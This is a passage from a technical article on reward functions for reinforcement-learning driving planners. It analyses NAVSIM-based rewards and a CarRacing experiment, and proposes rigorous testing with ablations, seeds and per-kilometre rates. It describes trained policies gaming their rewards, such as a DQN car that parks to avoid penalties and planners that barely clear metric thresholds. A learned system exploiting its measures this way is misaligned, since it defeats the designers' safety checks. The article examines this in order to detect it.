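|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score as one number | 87.8 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 88.1 |
| Separate metrics | 88.6 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 87.4 |

The separate rewards gave slightly safer plans with slightly less progress. Yao and colleagues report a single figure for each version, with no spread across training runs, so some of these small gains may be due to chance.

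Instead of running a simulation for every plan, they look up the most similar of 8,192 trajectories whose metrics they have calculated in advance. This cut training from 64 hours to 14, but it can produce wrong rewards in close cases. A plan that clips the van's corner can receive the reward of a similar trajectory that just misses it, and a TTC value near the threshold can likewise end up on the wrong side.

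### A progress bonus for safe plans only

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, keep the NAVSIM score R but add a bonus for progress that only compliant plans receive:

$$R^{\text{pos}} = R + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[NC = DAC = TTC = C = 1]\; EP\,(2 - EP)$$

The bracket is 1 if the plan passes all four tests and 0 otherwise. λ is a fixed weight that Ma and colleagues set to 0 in the first stage of reinforcement learning for the car's positions and to 1 in the second.

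The careful drive gets a bonus of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which raises its score to 1.54. The late pass gets no bonus and stays at 0.54, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 1.00. The bonus can therefore strengthen the car's incentive to make progress without adding any reward for taking risks. Among plans that pass the tests, raising progress from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.13 points instead of 0.04.

The threshold is again the weak point. When two plans pass the TTC test, the faster one gets the larger bonus, even if it barely passes.

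Training the part of the planner that corrects positions raised the planner's NAVSIM score from 87.6 to 88.7. This training included an initial supervised phase and both stages of reinforcement learning, so the gain does not measure the effect of the bonus alone.

### Multiplied factors with subtracted penalties

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, use both multiplication and subtraction. Their planner learns offline, from recorded driving, without trying out actions in a simulator. It plans 3.2 seconds at a time, and each step h of the plan earns

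$$r_h = p_h \prod_k f_h^k - c_h^{\text{area}} - c_h^{\text{ttc}}$$

where p_h is progress along the route. The factors f cover the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, TTC and comfort, and none of them falls below 0.1, so a badly driven step still earns something for progress. The two terms c are extra penalties for situations that are almost critical. If the plan leads to a collision or takes the car more than half a metre off the road, the whole plan gets −5 and the learner counts no later rewards.

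This design grades danger instead of using a single threshold. The TTC factor varies as TTC falls from 3 to 0.5 seconds, and the subtracted penalty applies below 0.95 seconds. When a car has stopped in the path of a lorry, it makes no progress, so the multiplying factors have nothing to reduce, but the subtracted penalty still gives the policy an incentive to move. Because the penalty can push the reward below zero, a dangerous step can score worse than standing still, which is impossible in CaRL until the episode ends. Selim and colleagues list the thresholds for these penalties but not their sizes, so it is impossible to work out when a risky plan would score below a stationary one.

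The paper also describes a constraint that keeps the planner close to recorded behaviour, including how other road users moved in the same scene. In training, however, the constraint is a penalty with a fixed weight for anything beyond a set tolerance. The weight doesn't change with how often the planner breaks the constraint, so this is closer to a weighted sum than to constrained learning with a multiplier.

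Selim and colleagues compare three planners with the same network and training data, and report mean scores over ten checkpoints. On the nuPlan benchmark that CaRL used, imitation alone scored 89.8 with recorded traffic and 82.4 with reactive traffic. Adding the reward changed these scores to 89.4 and 83.4, and adding the constraint gave 91.3 and 84.3. The standard deviations are between 1 and 2 points, so the reward on its own made no clear difference on this benchmark. They did not test the reward's parts separately. CaRL matches their best score with recorded traffic and is 6 points ahead with reactive traffic, but it trained in the simulator for 500 million steps, half of the time with reactive traffic.

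## Testing the new terms in simulation

A designer has to test whether a new reward produces better driving than the old one. In an experiment presented at the IECON conference in 2023, Wu and colleagues trained policies with two rewards, one with a tiny risk penalty and the other with a large one. A PPO policy trained with the tiny penalty left the track 721 times in 1,000 test drives, compared with 5 times for one trained with the large penalty.

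The experiment uses a simple racing game, but Wu and colleagues published the size of every reward term. Readers can therefore work out by hand what each term encourages and how much the result proves.

### The task and the two rewards

The game is CarRacing. The policy receives a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image of the car and the surrounding track from above. Fifty times a second, it picks one of five actions: steer left, steer right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The car has to stay on the track and avoid red blocks.

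The standard game, documented in Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, has no obstacles. Wu and colleagues cite a version modified by the developer NotAnyMike, who describes it in *Solving Car Racing with Proximal Policy Optimisation*. A related project by NotAnyMike includes a driving task with obstacles, and in its instructions NotAnyMike warns users to install the modified version instead of the standard one. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to install the modified version.

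The reward is a plain sum of four terms:

$$R = r_{\text{exp}} + r_{\text{obs}} + r_{\text{risk}} + r_{\text{alive}}$$

These are, in order, an exploration bonus for reaching a new part of the track, a collision penalty for hitting a block, a risk penalty and a living cost. Wu and colleagues call their two versions default and reshaped:

| Setting | Default | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | +1 | +1.4 |
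| Risk penalty | −1 | −200 |
| Collision penalty | −600 | −600 |
| Living cost | −1 | −1 |
| Longest training episode | 700 steps (14 s) | 1,200 steps (24 s) |

A training episode also ends when the car hits a block, when a risky situation lasts more than 5 seconds, or when the accumulated reward reaches +3,000 or −400. Each episode starts at a random place on the track.

### The test results

Wu and colleagues trained a DQN, a DDPG and a PPO policy with each reward, then ran every policy for 1,000 test drives. They counted how often the car left the track and how often it came near the edge. In the notes to the released code, Wu and Zhang define the edge zone as the strip between the grass and a yellow dashed line.

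| Policy and reward | Left the track | Came near the edge | Total survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, default | 0 | 47 | 1,628 s |
| DQN, reshaped | 0 | 42 | 1,693 s |
| DDPG, default | 771 | 3,172 | 1,278 s |
| DDPG, reshaped | 769 | 3,156 | 1,328 s |
| PPO, default | 721 | 5,323 | 1,654 s |
| PPO, reshaped | 5 | 3,177 | 3,706 s |

Only PPO's results changed much. Its car came near the edge 40% fewer times even though it survived more than twice as long, so the rate fell from 3.2 to 0.86 times per second. DDPG's results hardly changed, and Wu and colleagues think it may have needed more training. They define the task with five discrete actions but describe DDPG as an algorithm for continuous ones. They do not explain how they converted its outputs, which makes the comparison between algorithms unreliable.

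The DQN policy trained on the reshaped reward has the best record in the table for staying away from the edge because it chose "do nothing" at every step. NotAnyMike included this action so that a moving car could continue straight ahead at a steady speed. But a CarRacing car starts at rest and stays there if it never accelerates. This is the local optimum described earlier. The parked car loses 1 point per step, up to 400 in total, while an untrained car that sets off risks losing 600 by hitting a block.

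Wu and colleagues found this by counting the actions each policy took, and they rightly reject the policy as invalid. The table gives little support for their other conclusion, that the reshaped reward harmed DQN. With the default reward, the DQN car also never left the track in 1,000 drives and came near the edge only 47 times, so it probably hardly moved either. The few near-edge counts may come from drives that started close to the edge.

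### Which change made the difference

Wu and colleagues increased the exploration bonus, the risk penalty and the episode length at the same time, so PPO's improvement could come from any one of these changes or a combination of them.

The living cost makes raising the bonus from 1 to 1.4 more important, even though it looks like the smallest change. If the terms apply at every step, a step that reaches a new part of the track earns 1 − 1 = 0 points with the default reward and 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 points with the reshaped one. With the default reward, the car therefore earns nothing even for perfect progress, and it loses a point on each step that reaches nothing new.

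The risk penalty grew 200-fold. If it applies at every step, three steps of risky driving (0.06 seconds) draw the same penalty as hitting a block, although Wu and colleagues describe the risk penalty as mild. Two risky steps at the start of an episode would be enough to reach −400 and end it, so the penalty would work almost like a rule that ends the episode at the first sign of danger.

The longer episode limit probably mattered least. The simulator's source code, of which Tang published a modified copy, divides the track into short tiles and marks each one as visited when the car first touches it. Wu and colleagues rely on a built-in check for unvisited states, which is probably this one. In Gymnasium's example of a good lap, the car finishes in 732 steps. If the track has 300 tiles, that car reaches a new tile on 41% of its steps, and the lap is worth

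$$300 \times 1 - 732 = -432$$

with the default reward. The car would reach the −400 limit at about step 678 and never finish. A slower car would reach it sooner, and a parked one after 400 steps, so few episodes would last long enough for a limit of 700 steps to matter.

With the reshaped reward, the same lap scores 420 − 732 = −312 points, which is better than the parked car's −400. A single risk penalty lowers the lap's score to −512, so a car that drives well but incurs one penalty scores worse than a car that never moves.

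The program may not work exactly like this. On a 300-tile track, the bonuses for new tiles total at most 420 points, so no car could reach the upper limit of 3,000. Either the track is far longer or the program awards the bonus more than once per tile.

### A default that is not the simulator's own

The comparison also depends on the baseline reward. CarRacing's built-in reward is −0.1 per step, 1,000/N for each new tile on a track of N tiles, and −100 for driving far off the track. On a 300-tile track, each new tile earns 3.3 points, enough to offset the per-step penalty for 33 steps. In Wu and colleagues' default reward, a tile offsets the penalty for one step.

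The 732-step lap scores 926.8 with the simulator's own reward and −432 with their default reward. Their per-step penalty of 1 is ten times the simulator's. The +1 reward may come from NotAnyMike's version, which caps the reward at 1 point per step so that the car has less incentive to take tight bends too fast.

A reward that gives no net gain in points for a good lap is a weak baseline. PPO's improvement shows that the reshaped reward beats this baseline, but the reshaped reward could still be worse than the one supplied with the game. NotAnyMike trained a PPO policy on CarRacing without a 200-point risk penalty, and it brakes before bends and recovers from skids.

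### What counts as risky

Wu and colleagues define the risk penalty in two ways. In their explanation, it applies when the car drives off the track onto the grass, which they treat as survivable because the car can come back. In their summary of the penalties, it applies when the car gets close to the edge. The two definitions produce different incentives because only the second penalises near misses.

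If the penalty applies near the edge, the results are hard to explain, because PPO's car came near the edge 3.2 times per test drive and two penalties of 200 would normally have ended the drive. If the penalty applies only on the grass, driving near the edge brought no extra penalty, and the policy learned to keep away from the edge because that made leaving the track less likely. The experiment then tests a heavier penalty for an accident rather than a penalty for risk.

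It also matters whether the car loses 200 points at every risky step or once each time it enters the edge zone. If no limit ended the episode, a car that drifts through the zone for half a second would lose 5,000 points under the first rule and 200 under the second. The training notebooks that Wu and Zhang released should specify the rule, which a designer would need to know before reusing the value of −200.

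### What ended the test drives

The test drives had no time limit and ended when the accumulated reward reached +3,000 or −400. Wu and colleagues do not state which of the two reward functions they used to calculate it. If they scored each policy with its own reward function, the policies were tested under different rules. A car with the default reward could drive onto the grass and return, losing only a few points, while a second mistake would almost certainly end the drive for a car with the reshaped reward.

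PPO's average survival time rose from 1.7 to only 3.7 seconds per drive. No car could earn 3,000 points in that time, because even at 0.4 points per step it would need 7,500 steps, or 150 seconds. The drives must therefore have ended at −400, although the car left the track only 5 times in 1,000 drives.

The living cost alone takes 8 seconds to reach that limit. The drives averaged 3.7 seconds, so fewer than half can have lasted 8 seconds. In the rest, the car must have lost points to risk penalties or a collision. The table doesn't count collisions with the blocks, even though avoiding them is one of the task's two requirements. The PPO policy may have learned to stay on the track but still hit a block within a few seconds.

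The survival times themselves may be unreliable. There are three ways to work out how many steps the parked DQN policy took, and they disagree:

- At 1 point per step, a parked car should last 400 steps per drive, or 400,000 steps over the whole test.
- A total survival time of 1,693 seconds at 50 steps per second gives about 85,000 steps.
- The chart of action counts, where this policy's steps should all appear under "do nothing", has an axis that ends at about 40,000.

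The times may come from the computer's clock rather than the simulated one, or the chart may cover only part of the test. If every time is wrong by the same factor, the comparison between the two PPO policies is still valid, but the figures in seconds are not.

The fall from 721 departures to 5 is too large to be chance variation among test drives. It could still be due to luck in training, because Wu and colleagues report one set of results for each policy and no spread across repeated runs. The result justifies a better test with repeated training runs.

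### Separating the terms

A better test would train policies with every combination of the two main changes. Since the episode limit seems to matter little, the designer can fix it at 1,200 steps. That leaves four versions of the reward. Suppose they give these average numbers of near-edge entries per lap (the figures are invented):

| | Exploration +1 | Exploration +1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk −1 | 40 | 38 |
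| Risk −200 | 15 | 10 |

The effect of the risk penalty is the average of the two vertical differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(15-40)+(10-38)\big] = -26.5$$

The penalty removes 25 entries with the small bonus and 28 with the large one, so the larger bonus makes it slightly more effective. In this example, the risk penalty accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Wu and colleagues, however, argue for combining the terms because they expect a large penalty without a larger bonus to leave the car stuck. They are right if the version in the lower left corner parks and completes no laps.

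The tests should include the simulator's own reward as a fifth version, to show whether the new terms improve on it.

All versions also need the same amount of training, measured in steps. According to Wu and Zhang's notes, the policies were trained for 1,000 episodes. Episodes were limited to 700 steps with the default reward and 1,200 with the reshaped one, which allows totals of up to 0.7 million and 1.2 million steps, so the reshaped policies may have had more practice. Both totals are small compared with the roughly 10 million steps NotAnyMike trained for, which took around 12 hours on a desktop computer. A comparison made much earlier in training may only show which reward lets a policy learn faster.

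### Repeating the training

As the DDPG runs on Torcs showed, two training runs with the same settings can produce very different drivers. Each repetition therefore needs a new random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the random choices during training. If R is the number of training runs and E the number of test drives per run, the standard error of the average result is

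$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{drive}}^2}{R\,E}}$$

where σ_run is the spread between trained policies and σ_drive the spread between one policy's test drives. More test drives shrink only the second part. For a policy that crashes in half of its drives, 1,000 drives fix its own crash rate to within a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If crash rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 16 points, the total standard error with one run is still about 16.

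That is about the spread that Abouelazm and colleagues measured for the baseline in their 2026 intersection experiment. With the same spread for two rewards, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would be roughly:

| Training runs per reward | Uncertainty in the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±37 points |
| 5 | ±24 points |
| 10 | ±15 points |
| 20 | ±10 points |

Three runs can reveal only a very large effect. Ten runs for each of five rewards, at 12 hours each, would take 600 hours, or 25 days on one computer like NotAnyMike's. A laboratory with ten such computers could finish in less than three days, so this is practical for CarRacing. It would be much harder in a realistic simulator, so a designer may want to compare many rewards in a faster one and repeat only the most promising comparison in the realistic one.

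Every policy should drive on the same set of tracks from the same starting positions. Otherwise one reward may look better because its policies happened to get easier tracks. The designer should also choose the main measure before looking at the results. With half a dozen measures, one will often favour the new reward by chance.

### Scoring outside the reward

The returns of policies trained on different rewards are not comparable, as Wu and colleagues point out about their training curves. They were right to count departures and near-edge entries instead. But they used the accumulated reward to decide when to end test drives, so the survival times still depended on the reward.

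A fixed rule for ending each drive would avoid this. For example, every drive could end when the car finishes a lap, hits a block, stays on the grass for 5 seconds or has driven for 60 seconds. The designer can then report the share of laps completed, collisions with blocks, departures from the track, near-edge entries and average speed. Delavari and colleagues find that the most common measures in CARLA are success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score.

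A measure is no longer an independent check on the policy once it becomes part of the reward, as the planners trained on NAVSIM's score show. If the designer penalises entries into a 1-metre edge zone, the policy may learn to drive 1.01 metres from the edge. This would be visible in the full distribution of distances but not in a count of entries into the zone.

### Events per kilometre

A safety test should also divide its counts by the distance driven. The parked DQN car had 0 departures over roughly 0 metres, which gives no meaningful rate. A test that reported distance first would have rejected the car immediately.

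The same correction could change the result for PPO. Near-edge entries per second fell by a factor of 3.75, but the rate per metre would be unchanged if the reshaped policy drove at just over a quarter of the default policy's speed. Wu and colleagues don't report speeds or distances, but they do report that the reshaped policy brakes much more, and that PPO moves forward more slowly than DDPG because it interrupts its acceleration too often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from driving more slowly.

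When a test has no crashes, the distance driven still limits what it can show. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a crash-free test over D kilometres gives a 95% upper limit on that rate of about

$$\frac{3}{D}$$

crashes per kilometre. Braoui and colleagues' 38 km without a collision are therefore compatible with one crash every 13 km. To show with the same confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 100,000 km, a designer would need 300,000 km without a crash, which at 50 km/h takes 6,000 hours.

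Near misses are more common than crashes, so estimating their rate takes much less driving. If a policy has one near miss every 10 km, a 1,000 km test will include about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Near misses are therefore worth counting, but they are not enough on their own, because a reward can reduce the kind of near miss it penalises without changing the crash rate.

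### Unfamiliar tracks and strange behaviour

Wu and colleagues tested all the policies on one track, varying only the starting position. A policy that has learned that track's bends could do well there but fail on other tracks. CarRacing generates a new track for every episode by default, so testing on hundreds of tracks takes no extra setup. The designer should keep the test tracks separate from those used to adjust the weights, because the weights may suit only the tracks they were tuned on.

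New tracks have the same colours and background as the old ones, but Tang's modified versions of the game change the colours of the road and grass, add bars at the sides of the picture, or replace the green background with noise or video. If a policy stays on the road in the standard game but leaves it when the grass changes colour, it has learned to recognise a shade of green rather than the edge of the road. For a policy that has to avoid obstacles, the designer should also vary their number and position, including placing some just beyond a bend.

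Finally, someone has to look at what the car does. The DQN policy had better safety scores than any policy that drove, but Wu and colleagues' count of actions showed that it was idle. Videos can reveal faults that action counts miss. In one of NotAnyMike's recordings, a trained car slips off the track, recovers, and drives off in the wrong direction. While going the wrong way, it stays on the road and keeps accelerating and steering, so neither its track departures nor its actions would look unusual.

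The designer should watch the lowest-scoring drives, the highest-scoring drives and a random sample of the rest. A loophole in the measures is most likely to appear in the highest-scoring drives.

### From the simulator to the road

A policy can pass all of these tests and still be unable to drive a real car. The reward function is needed only during training, but the policy has to work with a real car's sensors, controls and surroundings.

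The CarRacing policy depends on a bird's-eye view, which no real car has. *Learn To Race* (Herman, 2021) describes CarRacing as a simple environment that offers only bird's-eye-view observations. A real car would have to reconstruct this view from cameras and other sensors, with errors and gaps, so the edge zone, which is exact in the game, would become an estimate. If that estimate is off by 30 centimetres, a policy that has learned to keep a 20-centimetre margin may already have driven onto the verge.

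The game car also handles differently. It is a powerful rear-wheel-drive car, and Gymnasium warns players not to accelerate and turn at the same time. With the five discrete actions in NotAnyMike's version, every left turn uses full left lock, and the car cannot brake and steer in the same step. The frequent braking that helps PPO keep the car on the track may be a response to these controls. On a road, such braking could cause a rear-end collision.

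This game has no other drivers, only blocks that never brake, cut in or make room, so its results cannot show how a policy treats traffic. The experiment tests a penalty for being near an edge and provides no evidence about time to collision or safe following distances. CARLA includes traffic, but a low rate of near misses there is weak evidence of a low rate on a real road if the simulated drivers are too forgiving.

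A driving policy can fail when it is moved to a different simulated town, as happened with DriveVLM-RL. A move to real roads changes the sensors, the car and the traffic as well as the streets. Li and colleagues report that most surveys of the field identify safety, robustness and generalisation to new scenarios as limitations, and Delavari and colleagues list the transfer from simulation to reality among the open problems.

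Training the policy on a road from the start would avoid the transfer but make the collision penalty unusable. The policy can learn from the 600-point penalty only by hitting things, and a safety driver would have to take over before each crash. The designer could penalise the takeover instead, but the reward would then depend on how cautious the driver is, and a nervous driver would teach the policy to keep larger margins.

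A designer looking for a precedent for bringing simulator-trained policies to real driving could start with two 2020 papers cited by Wu and colleagues, *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving*, by Osiński and colleagues, and *Learning robust control policies for end-to-end autonomous driving from data-driven simulation*, by Amini and colleagues. A precedent is useful for choosing a reward only if it gives the reward terms and their sizes, and compares policies trained on different rewards in the same car. A single policy that drives well shows only that its reward was good enough with that car, training and roads.

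A designer with access to a test vehicle can check the simulator before trusting its ranking of rewards. The car drives a fixed set of manoeuvres on a closed track, with soft obstacles and a safety driver, and the designer records distances, speeds and near misses per kilometre in the same way as in the simulation. If the simulator predicts one near-edge entry every 10 km and the car has one every kilometre, the simulated margins are wrong, and the designer has to correct the simulator or widen the edge zone and train again. If one policy does better than another in simulation but worse on the track, the designer cannot use the simulator to decide which policy's reward is better.
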